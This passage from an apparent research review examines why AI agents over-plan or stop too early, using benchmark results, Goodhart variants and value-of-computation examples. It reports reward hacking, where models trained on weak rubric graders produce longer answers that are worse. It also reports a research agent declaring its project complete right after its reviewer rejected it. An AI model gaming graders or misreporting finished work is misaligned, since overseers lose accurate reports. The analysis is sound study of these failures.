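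The comparison within tasks is also confounded, because better models may simply take more steps. Together, the two results mean that the length of a run can't show whether the agent planned too much. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Failed runs tend to be longer, but their lengths overlap with those of successful runs. The clearest sign of failure is a search loop, in which the agent keeps searching without making progress.

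Much of the trouble in failed runs is in finding the right place to work. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that in 35 to 40 per cent of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agent never found the file that needed changing. These agents spent as long exploring the wrong files as agents in other failed runs spent exploring the right ones. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 command-line runs by hand. They found that failures typically began within the first few steps, mostly with a mistake about the facts, and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. This agrees with the replays by Shen and colleagues, who found that a wrong diagnosis was behind most of the runs they read closely.

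*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), a small study, classifies the steps in 347 runs of one system, DunCrew, as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Runs in which the agent planned, explored and then planned again without executing anything in between succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time, against 92.5 per cent for all runs. This was the only three-step pattern associated with significantly worse results. The pattern is a warning sign, but it may not cause the failures, since harder tasks might lead to both the second round of planning and the failure.

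### Runs that end at a limit or with nothing to show

There seems to be no published count of how many coding runs by 2026 models planned but never edited. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder successor to SWE-bench, has a failure class for agents that keep reading the same files and running searches "without ever progressing to an implementation phase". This nearly matches the definition of analysis paralysis, but it covers only the kind that consists of reading.

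Newer studies report how often runs hit a limit, and the rate varies widely with the limit and the model. *SWE-Serve* (2026) gives agents 210 minutes or 350 steps for engineering work on software that serves language models. Only 42 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, failed at one of those limits. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, allows 20 steps for tasks whose reference solutions take 10 on average and at most 18. Claude Opus 5 hit the cap in 0.5 per cent of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2 per cent. With a cap of 40 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash still ran out in 44.1 per cent of rounds, and its pass rate rose only from 3 to 13 per cent. It used the extra steps to re-read files, repeat invented commands and reason at length. The budget was large enough for the tasks, so over-planning may account for some of these rounds, but the figures do not separate it from confusion.

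Chen and colleagues found a similar split between models on tasks that no agent could finish without outside help. The four models that often reached the 80-step limit continued for a median of 66 to 74 steps after encountering enough evidence to show that they were stuck, compared with 7 to 21 steps for the other four.

*Codoku* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles about how programs behave, comes closest to counting the runs by recent models that produce no solution. Out of 1,500 runs, 876 failed, and 815 of those ended without a candidate solution. Most of the failed runs reached the time limit. Every successful run executed at least one candidate, and typically five, while only 17 per cent of the failed runs executed any.

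Not all of these runs count as over-planning, though, because working out the answer is most of the task in a puzzle, and an agent without a candidate answer has nothing to execute. Some of these agents may have held back a partial answer that they should have tried, while others probably never had one. Only replaying the runs could distinguish the two cases.

The harness can also cause empty results. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deletes parts of an agent's history while it works, to test how much it needs to remember. In the six mini-SWE-agent setups that solved fewer than 35 tasks, between 38 and 94 runs ended without a patch. In the most extreme setups, the agent never saw any tool output, so it couldn't learn what was in the files it opened. Counting empty patches alone would not distinguish these runs from ones where the agent planned too long.

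### Acting too early

Agents also fail by planning too little, and the evidence for this is at least as good as the evidence for over-planning. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. The tasks involved creating files, extracting text, analyzing spreadsheets and querying databases. He found four recurring failures. One is acting without looking, such as guessing how a database is organized instead of inspecting it. The others are replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under load with malformed tool calls or endless loops.

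Roig's setup made early action more likely to turn up than over-planning. All three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) ran with extended reasoning switched off, and each could write at most 8,000 tokens per round for up to 20 rounds, which left little room to over-plan. Roig also works for Kamiwaza AI, the company behind the benchmark, and he chose the categories as he read. His work is good evidence that acting too early is a recurring fault in models of that type, but it does not show how common it is relative to over-planning.

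Mehtiyev and Assunção's larger comparison found a similar pattern. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (−0.78). On one Django bug, GPT-4 repeatedly edited the code, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4, in the same harness and with almost the same number of steps, read the code, reproduced the bug and fixed it with a single edit.

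These correlations have two limits. The agents that edited at once, such as the one built on Claude 3 Opus, also had the weakest models, so editing at once may be a symptom of weakness rather than its cause. The measure also covers only the first ten steps, so it supports reading for nine steps over reading for none but doesn't show whether reading for forty helps. The researchers also found that how an agent began barely changed with the size of the fix a task needed. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately on every task, and Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands waited until about step nine on every task. An agent with such a fixed habit could plan too little on one task and too much on another.

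Changing the harness while keeping the same model gives better evidence. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) removes planning from the harness of a small model, Nemotron-3 30B. The share of the model's unsolved runs that failed at finding the right file rose from 56.3 to 73.8 per cent, which the paper links to runs that ended too early. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents must get published research software running, failed runs spent less time inspecting the environment and more time retrying installations than successful runs.

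Agents can also stop with most of their budget left. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows two agents through long research projects in which each could check its remaining tokens, computing power and time. Both finished with less than half of their API budget spent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The other ruled out all six approaches it considered within the first 14 hours and never revised its solution after that, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration, arguing that the models learned from human data and do not recognize how much an agent can get done in a few hours.

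## Is planning completeness a proxy that agents optimise?

Step counts and limit rates show how agents spend their budgets, but not why some keep planning. Under the Goodhart explanation, the agent, or the process that trained it, optimises for a complete plan instead of the result. This could produce a long, orderly plan with no code, but an agent would leave much the same trajectory if it overrated another round of planning, did not know its budget, or copied the habits of careful engineers. The explanation therefore needs evidence for each of its steps.

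### Four ways a measure can fail

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a pattern in the data is likely to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. It describes four variants, each of which gives a different account of how a plan could look better while the run goes worse.

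In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, *M* = *G* + *ε*. Choosing the plan with the highest score therefore means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky error. If quality and error vary by the same amount, a plan that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. An agent that drafts several plans and keeps the most complete one will therefore overrate it. The agent will still usually get a better plan than by picking at random, so regressional Goodhart explains disappointing plans better than it explains endless planning.

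The harm grows if the grader's rare mistakes are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But when the errors have a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the highest scores correlate negatively with the goal. A grader that occasionally gives top marks to a worthless plan could produce this negative correlation, because such plans would be common among the highest scores.

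Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A limited budget can create such a range for plans. A fuller plan can raise the chance of success as long as planning leaves at least *c*, the amount needed for implementation. Once less than *c* remains, the chance drops to zero, even though the plan keeps getting more complete and may be improving. This variant matches the definition of over-planning most closely, and it can occur even when the plan and the grader are both good.

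Causal Goodhart can arise when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. An agent that has found a bug can both write a detailed plan and fix the bug. If an operator tells every agent to write a detailed plan, agents that haven't found the bug will write one too, and detail no longer indicates understanding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same point about answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to grade answers may learn to favor length, and optimizing for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

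Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In planning, the second party could be an agent that needs a reviewer's approval before it may edit anything and learns which wording gets approved. This variant can't apply if nobody grades the agent's plans.

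### The argument in premises

Applied to over-planning, the Goodhart explanation runs as follows:

1. Something steers the agent by how complete its plan looks.
2. In ordinary runs, agents with more complete plans succeed more often.
3. Steering hard by completeness weakens or breaks that link.
4. So the agent keeps spending its budget on the plan after this has stopped helping, and too little remains for implementation.

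The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that planning never counts against the agent on the measure it pursues. An agent that aimed for a complete plan, but knew that it had six turns left and that the fix would take two, could stop planning after four. The Goodhart explanation therefore works only for agents that do not weigh the plan against the budget, and such agents might over-plan even if they weren't pursuing completeness.

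An agent's training rewards, its prompt and harness, or its own judgement of whether it is ready to start could steer it towards complete plans. The evidence for these three differs a lot.

### Rewards during training

A developer can reward a model for writing a plan that nobody carries out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this with research plans. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten grading criteria for each goal, and trained Qwen3-30B with a reward equal to the share of criteria its plan met. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans. They did not run the planned experiments because that would be slow and expensive. *PaperGym* (2026), which also trains models on scored research plans, adds that a plan, unlike a program, has no automatic check.

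In their early experiments, Goel and colleagues saw the plans become much longer. They had expected this, because a longer plan is likely to meet more of the criteria and model judges tend to prefer longer text. In response, they set a strict length limit for the final plan and penalized any plan that exceeded it, but did not limit the model's reasoning beforehand.

This is the clearest case of a reward for how good a plan looks, but it differs from a coding agent running out of budget because the plan was the product in this study. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 per cent of the goals. The result could explain over-planning by a coding agent only if its developer had trained it on plan scores and the habit had carried over to tasks with a budget. Goel and colleagues tested neither condition.

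Developers can also reward individual reasoning steps. This encourages long plans if the rewards are summed, because each additional step that the grader accepts earns more. If the rewards are averaged, an additional step raises the reward only if it scores above the average of the others.

### Prompts and harnesses

The pressure could instead come from the software around the model. SWE-agent, a harness for repository tasks, includes a standard plan in its system prompt: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, then validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran this harness with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small under eight versions of the prompt, including one with no plan.

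All four models solved fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified without the plan. The two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it, and DeepSeek-R1's solve rate fell substantially. Solve rates for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell only slightly, because they followed much of the standard plan without instructions. All four models did better when the plan was added back to the history every five steps than when they saw it only once.

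So a prompt can change how much an agent reads and tests before it edits, and in these models the extra preparation helped. But the harness gave the agents no credit for completing a phase, so the experiment doesn't show that agents pursue completeness. The results also don't show how many runs used up their budget before the first edit.

To-do lists and approval steps could put more direct pressure on agents to optimise plan completeness. An agent can make its plan look further along merely by adding or ticking off entries. If a reviewer model has to approve the plan before the agent may edit, the reviewer sees only the plan, and when asked to look for gaps it can nearly always name one. Each round of review then makes the plan more complete and leaves less budget for implementation.

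One developer's log describes something similar with task counts in place of plans. Commit, an autonomous agent system for software operations, ran for 38 days in spring 2026 and created 3,083 tasks, assigning 92.2 per cent of them to itself. It logged 1,192 monitoring tasks and 520 building tasks. Its operators conclude that an agent that optimises for completing tasks will drift towards safe work that is easy to verify, but this is a guess about the cause because they give no comparison with a system that used a different measure. They also say the agent spent about 69 per cent of its time on monitoring, but this figure matches the monitoring share of the two task counts and is probably not a measurement of time. The monitoring total may reflect a few runaway tasks more than a general preference, since 170 monitoring subtasks came from a single third-party badge that was never going to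 become available.

### The model's own sense of readiness

Even with no grader or list, the model has to decide on every turn whether it knows enough to start, and it might base that decision on how finished its plan looks. The timing of the first edit in a trajectory is indirect evidence of this, since an agent that waits for its plan to look complete should start sooner on easy tasks than on hard ones.

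GPT-5 mini fits this pattern. Liu and colleagues found that on easier bugs it often went straight from reading to patching, while on harder ones it more often wrote a reproducing test first. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands does not fit. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that it began editing at about step nine whatever the size of the fix, which looks more like a habit than a judgement. Even GPT-5 mini's behaviour is weak evidence that it optimises for planning completeness, because an agent that correctly judged how much it needed to know would also take longer on harder bugs.

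There is better evidence that models can mistake unfinished work for finished work. One model in Jarmak's trials always submitted its work but failed the task more often than not. However, its error was stopping too soon rather than over-planning.

### Whether complete plans succeed more often

The evidence that more complete plans succeed more often is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web) and SWE-bench Verified. Each model first chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed list of steps, a list that it revised after each step, a set of subgoals for separate workers, or several candidate plans to try in full before keeping the best result. In one condition, the model wrote its plan and then worked in the ordinary agent loop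 with the plan in its history. In another, a separate program for each kind of plan controlled the run and enforced the plan's structure.

In the ordinary loop, the agents often abandoned their plans. A rule-based check counted a plan as preserved if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in the declared order, even with other actions in between. The researchers report that agents preserved 22 to 45 per cent of plans on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but their detailed results include a lower figure of 12 per cent for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench. In those results, agents preserved 42 to 68 per cent of plans on WebArena.

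On ALFWorld, the agents preserved 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline is expected, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. But Gemma-4-26B's rate fell from 50 to 5 per cent, and it would have stayed above a third if the model had been as likely to keep each step in the longer plans as in the shorter ones. Adding steps to make a plan look more complete may therefore make the agent less likely to follow it.

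These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the check agreed only modestly with two human annotators (κ of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotators agreed with each other about as much (0.35). Leaving a plan can also be sensible when the agent learns something new.

The table shows the solve rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | No written plan | Plan in the history, ordinary loop | Program for the kind of plan the model chose | Best of the four programs |
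|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Writing a plan and leaving it in the history changed the solve rate by at most four percentage points in either direction. Enforcing the plan helped much more on ALFWorld and somewhat on SWE-bench. The last column overstates the gain, because Oota and colleagues picked the best program after seeing all the results. On ALFWorld and both web benchmarks, the best program was the one that tries several plans, which gives it more attempts at the task. On ALFWorld, this program still did better than three ordinary runs with the same judge choosing among them.

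Oota and colleagues also had a judge model score the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task. The scores hardly predicted success, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18 across tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans averaged 2.84 both in the ordinary loop and when a program revised the list after each step, but it solved 48 per cent of tasks in the loop and 64 per cent with the program. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate with success. We would expect this pattern if models had already learned to write plans that a judge scores highly, but also if the score had never measured much.

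Detailed plans did better in one comparison. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 84 per cent of tasks with subgoal plans of about 13 steps, and 63 per cent with revisable lists of about four. It finished every step of a subgoal plan within its budget on only 37 per cent of tasks, so it apparently solved almost half of all the tasks without finishing the plan. Many of the additional steps were unnecessary.

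An agent can also fail because it can't carry out a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents correct plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had marked the subgoals, GPT-5-nano turned them into sentences, and the researchers corrected the sentences. GPT-5-nano completed all the steps of 38.5 per cent of these plans and succeeded on 36.4 per cent of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3 per cent. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the links it opened directly did not exist. These are small models from 2025, and a model judged their success, but the results show that an agent with a sound plan can fail without over-planning.

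GPT-5-nano's plans were more detailed than the human plans, with 5.51 subgoals on average against 3.04, and they led to more actions (11.94 against 7.08). They left out only 4.2 per cent of the human steps, but 29.4 per cent of their own steps matched nothing in the human plan. Agents carried out the human plans more successfully. Some of the extra detail helped, though. In 68 per cent of the cases where the model split a human step into smaller ones, the agent could carry out the smaller steps but not the original.

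### What happens when completeness becomes the target

The evidence that pressure breaks the link comes from experiments on written answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with a list of weighted criteria for each question. A grading model marked each criterion *k* as met (*g*ₖ = 1) or not (*g*ₖ = 0), and since all the weights *w*ₖ in their data were positive, the reward came to

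*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

With this reward, adding a paragraph may raise the score by meeting another criterion, and an irrelevant or mistaken paragraph lowers the score only if it undoes a criterion that the answer had already met.

The researchers compared the training grader's marks with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When they trained with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the three stronger models' scores levelled off. Early in training on the medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as satisfied. By the end, they rejected 65 per cent. With a stronger training grader, the share was 15 to 21 per cent and showed no upward trend.

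Training with the stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who saw only the answers preferred the untrained one. The trained model improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present. Its factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in small medical models. After training, the models' coverage scores rose but their scores on physicians' criteria fell. Given no criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in about two of every three pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in nearly all. One answer from a trained model, to a question about a baby's fever, ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

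This is strong evidence that rewarding completeness can make text longer, fuller and worse. It is only indirect evidence about plans, because these models answered questions in a single reply, without tools or later work that needed part of the same budget. In Goel and colleagues' study of plans, training with a length limit produced plans that experts liked better. So rewarding completeness isn't always harmful, and a length limit may prevent much of the harm.

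In the closest test on coding agents, Liu and colleagues added a phase to the standard plan in the prompt, telling agents to run the existing tests first. DeepSeek-V3 then solved fewer tasks, and they suggest that the long test output distracted it from finding the bug. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which ran those tests anyway, solved nearly as many tasks as before. A fuller plan can therefore do harm by adding work the agent doesn't normally do, but the researchers wrote this plan, and no agent was trying to make it complete.

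### Explanations that need no proxy

An agent may pursue the right result but overestimate how much another round of planning will help. Bai and colleagues found that models underestimate their own token use, and an agent that underestimates the tokens needed for implementation will think it has room for more planning than it does. Misjudgement can also make an agent stop early, as with the two research agents that finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. Optimising for plan completeness could cause both errors too, since a plan can look complete too soon. The two explanations are therefore hard to tell apart from failures alone.

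An agent may also ignore its budget, and it has to when the harness hides how much remains. Ignoring the budget is enough to make over-planning possible, whatever the agent is optimising for.

Imitation is another possible cause. Language models learn from text in which engineers lay out careful plans, and an agent may write such a plan because competent replies usually begin that way. The experiment without a plan in the prompt partly supports this, because Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed most of the standard workflow. But Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the models learned the workflow from text or from rewards during training, and they also suspect some models had seen solutions to the benchmark's tasks.

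Some over-planning may come directly from prompts that ask for thoroughness. Aghzal and colleagues' instructions for plain-language plans told the model to consider whether each subgoal could be broken down into lower-level actions. This could explain much of the over-detailed planning they observed, even if the model has no hidden preference for completeness. It is also the easiest explanation to check, since an operator can edit the prompt and rerun the same tasks.

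Prompts and trained habits are the explanations with the most direct support so far, because Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt and recorded what each model did. The idea that agents optimise planning completeness as a proxy is well supported only where a grader scores text that nobody acts on. It may still be true of coding agents, but it shouldn't be the first explanation for their failures.

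### Training on outcomes

Developers also train coding agents on whether the tests pass. A run that plans until it reaches the cap earns no reward, so this training should discourage over-planning, whatever its cause. This objection has some merit. If it is right, over-planning should be rarer in coding, where outcomes are easy to check, than in research or business tasks, where they aren't. The objection is also consistent with the wide gap between models in how often they run out of steps, although models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to training.

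Training on outcomes could still leave agents over-planning, because many tasks have no quick check. Goel and colleagues turned to plan scores for this reason. Their example is medicine, where they consider learning by trial and error infeasible. A model trained on a mixture of tasks could pick up its planning habits from the tasks whose outcomes nobody tested.

A reward for passing tests also doesn't penalise planning that fits within the training budget. Suppose training allows 200 turns and a model learns to read for 50 before it edits. The habit doesn't lower its reward in training, but under an operator's cap of 40 turns, the model runs out of turns before its first edit. Training would correct this only if it included tight budgets or penalised the number of turns used.

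The reward is also uninformative, because a zero at the end of a 40-turn run does not show which turns were wasted. This should slow the correction but not prevent it, because over many runs the agents that start implementing sooner will get more reward whenever doing so works better.

The objection applies equally to the rival explanations. Rewards for passing tests should also correct an agent that overrates planning or imitates long plans, so over-planning that survives such training doesn't by itself favor the Goodhart explanation.

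### What removing each part would show

The explanations imply different results if an operator removes the plan grader, the list tool or the prompt's planning instructions and reruns the same tasks under the same cap.

| Explanation | Without the plan grader | Without the list tool | Without the planning instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded plan scores | Less over-planning only after retraining | Planning moves into reasoning or messages | Little change |
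| The harness rewards completeness | Less, if the grader controls approval | Less, if the agent works to fill the list | Less, if they require a list or review |
| The model waits until its plan looks complete | Little change | Planning moves elsewhere | Little change |
| The model overrates planning | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The model ignores the budget | Little change | Little change | Little change |
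| The model imitates careful writing | Little change | Planning moves into messages | A small reduction at most |
| The prompt asks for thoroughness | Little change | Little change | Less at once |

Removing parts can therefore identify a harness or prompt that causes over-planning, but it can't distinguish between explanations that place the cause inside the model. Other tests could help with those. Showing the agent its remaining budget on every turn should help if it over-plans only because it can't see the budget. Giving it a finished plan should help if it waits for its plan to look complete, but an agent that imitates careful writing would probably write its own plan anyway. Aghzal and colleagues gave their agents finished plans, but they measured success, not how long the agents took to start implementing.

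An operator could test whether an agent optimises for planning completeness by giving it a planning checklist that includes items clearly irrelevant to the task. An agent that pursues completeness should work through every item, while one that overrates planning but still aims at the result should skip the irrelevant ones. The prompt would have to say that the items are optional, since otherwise an agent might complete the list merely because it was instructed to.

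Any of these tests should record the solve rate as well as the amount of planning, because a shorter planning phase is an improvement only if the agent then finishes more of its work. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt, the DeepSeek models took fewer steps before submitting but also solved fewer tasks.

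## When more planning is worth its cost

A planning step may lead an agent to a better fix, but it always uses tokens. It is worth taking if the likely improvement in the result justifies the tokens. The standard way to compare the two is decades older than language models.

### The value of computation

The comparison comes from research on metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason. The computer scientists Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), developed a version for game-playing programs, which have to decide how long to search before making a move. Thinking changes nothing outside the program, so it can pay off only by leading to a better action. The value of a planning step *c* is therefore the expected improvement in the action the agent ends up taking, minus the cost of the step:

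VOC(*c*) = E[maxₐ E(*U*(*a*) | *r*)] − maxₐ E(*U*(*a*)) − cost(*c*).

Here *U*(*a*) is the value of taking action *a*, and *r* is what the agent learns from the step. The expression in square brackets is the value of the best action once the agent knows *r*, and the outer E averages it over the possible values of *r*. The agent then subtracts the expected value of the action that looks best now and the cost of the step.

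Suppose an agent has traced a bug to either the parser (probability 0.6) or the cache (0.4) and has the budget to fix only one. If it acts now, it fixes the parser and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A test that identifies the cause would raise this to 100 per cent, so the test is worth running if the budget it uses would otherwise solve fewer than 0.4 tasks on average. Suppose instead that the agent could read the project's change history, which would move the parser's probability to 0.7 or 0.5 with equal chances. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch to the cache, so its expected success stays at 0.6. The reading would use up budget and might lead to a fuller plan, but the agent would still make the same edit.

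The comparison needs the cost term. The philosopher Brian Skyrms makes the same comparison for a person who can either act at once or first run a free experiment. The experiment can never lower the expected result, because the person could always ignore what it shows and act as before. An agent that treats planning as free will therefore never expect a planning step to do harm. For language models, even free planning carries some risk, because extra text can distract them, as Liu and colleagues suspected in DeepSeek-V3's case.

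### A worked example

Suppose an agent plans in steps of 10,000 tokens, and after *n* steps its chance of solving the task is

*p*(*n*) = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ.

Suppose an agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time without planning, and at most 90 per cent of the time however much it plans. After n planning steps, the plan's completeness is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so each step gains 60 per cent as much as the one before. Each step costs 0.05 of the value of a solved task.

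| Planning steps | Chance of success | Gain from the latest step | Chance of success minus planning cost | Plan completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | – | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.550 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.072 | 0.642 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.835 | 0.043 | 0.635 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 0.861 | 0.026 | 0.611 | 0.922 |
| 6 | 0.877 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 0.953 |

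The agent should stop planning after three steps, because a fourth would raise its chance of success by 0.043, less than the 0.05 deducted for each step. By the tenth step, its plan is 99 per cent complete and its chance of success is 0.897, but subtracting the deductions leaves 0.397, slightly less than the 0.400 it would have had without planning.

Completeness never stops rising, so an agent that maximises it never stops planning. This happens even though completeness exactly determines the chance of success in this example, where *p*(*n*) is always 0.4 plus half the completeness score. Ignoring the budget that planning uses is enough to cause over-planning. If the agent accounted for that budget but mistook completeness for its chance of success, it would stop after five steps, which is two too many but loses only 0.03 of a solved task.

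The right number of steps also depends on how much the task is worth. At the GPT-5 prices that Bai and colleagues recorded, a step that writes 10,000 tokens costs ten cents, or 0.05 of the value of a $2 task. If the task were worth $20, each step would cost 0.005 of its value, and the agent should take eight. If it were worth 40 cents, even the first step would cost more than it gained. If each step's text stays in the history for 40 more turns, re-reading the cached tokens adds five cents per step. Each step on the $2 task then costs 0.075 of its value, and the agent should stop after two.

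A real agent has no measurement of its own curve, and real curves need not be this smooth. Still, the gains do seem to shrink, as Zeng and colleagues found when they raised Kimi-K3's reasoning effort. An operator could estimate *p*(*n*) with the replays that test for over-planning, but each point on the curve would need many runs.

### Looking one step ahead

The agent in the table only had to check whether the benefit of the next step would outweigh the resources it used. This one-step-ahead rule rests on what Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption, that a program can value each step of computation as though it were the last before acting. *CogSci Summaries*, a site of reading notes, lists this among the simplifications in their later work, along with the "meta-greedy" choice to weigh computations one at a time rather than in sequences.

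The rule works for *p*(*n*) because the gains keep shrinking, so if the next step isn't worth taking, no later one is either. It fails when steps help only in combination. Suppose an agent has a simple patch that works 60 per cent of the time. A cleaner fix will work if, and only if, the installed version of a library has a particular function and the calling code passes its data in a particular format. The two conditions are independent, each holds with probability 0.5, and checking either one uses budget equivalent to 0.03 in success probability.

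If the agent checks only the library version and finds the function, the cleaner fix has a 50 per cent chance of working, still below the simple patch's 60 per cent. The check can't change what the agent does, so its value under the one-step rule is −0.03 and the agent stops planning. But if the agent checks both conditions, it has a 25 per cent chance of being able to use the cleaner fix, and its expected success is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. That is a gain of 0.10 for a cost of 0.06. Checking the format only if the function exists lowers the expected cost to 0.045.

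An agent that follows the rule with accurate estimates may plan too little, but it won't over-plan. It keeps planning only when taking one more step and then acting beats acting now, and in that case stopping now can't be the best choice. If an agent that follows the rule does over-plan, it must have overestimated the gain from a step or underestimated the resources the step would use.

Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, but they still used it to build an Othello program. The program, which used their algorithm MGSS*, soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

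One practical reason to accept the rule's mistakes is that calculating the best amount of planning exactly could use up an agent's whole budget. To decide perfectly whether to think more, the agent would have to consider every sequence of thoughts it might have and every result each one might produce. That problem is harder than the original task, a point that *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) traces to Russell and Wefald's 1991 work. Most later studies have used greedy or approximate rules, or have kept to very small problems.

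### Two puzzles about endless deferral

Philosophers and logicians have studied agents that put off acting forever, even though each delay looks reasonable to the agent. Two of their thought experiments resemble the case of an agent that keeps refining its plan.

In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock published a puzzle in the journal *Noûs* about when to drink a bottle of wine, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. A good wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. No day is the best one to drink it, because the next day is always better. An owner who always waits for the next day never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

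Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a related puzzle in which Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and so on without end. Each offer is good, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

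They reject two solutions. One is to exclude infinite cases from decision theory, which they call a craven retreat. The other is to say that each choice was rational but the pattern was not. They object that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule that applies only to the pattern gives nobody a reason to choose differently on any particular day. Their own solution relies on binding commitments made in advance, which let an agent avoid a loss that would be certain if it decided afresh each time.

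The other thought experiment is the procrastination paradox, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky formulated for machines that reason about their own future behaviour. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation a moment later, with the same program. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

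The agent keeps waiting because it trusts its later self too much. In the formal version, the agent acts only on what it can prove, and it accepts whatever its successor can prove with the same axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that fully trusts a successor just like itself is reasoning inconsistently. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify that trust, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same paradox in a system based on probabilities, so formal proof isn't the cause.

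They also describe two partial repairs. In one, the agent starts with a strong set of axioms that lets it trust a successor with slightly weaker ones, which can in turn trust a still weaker successor, and so on down to ordinary set theory. An agent that starts seven levels up can hand over to a successor at most seven times, so in the button problem it would presumably have to press by then.

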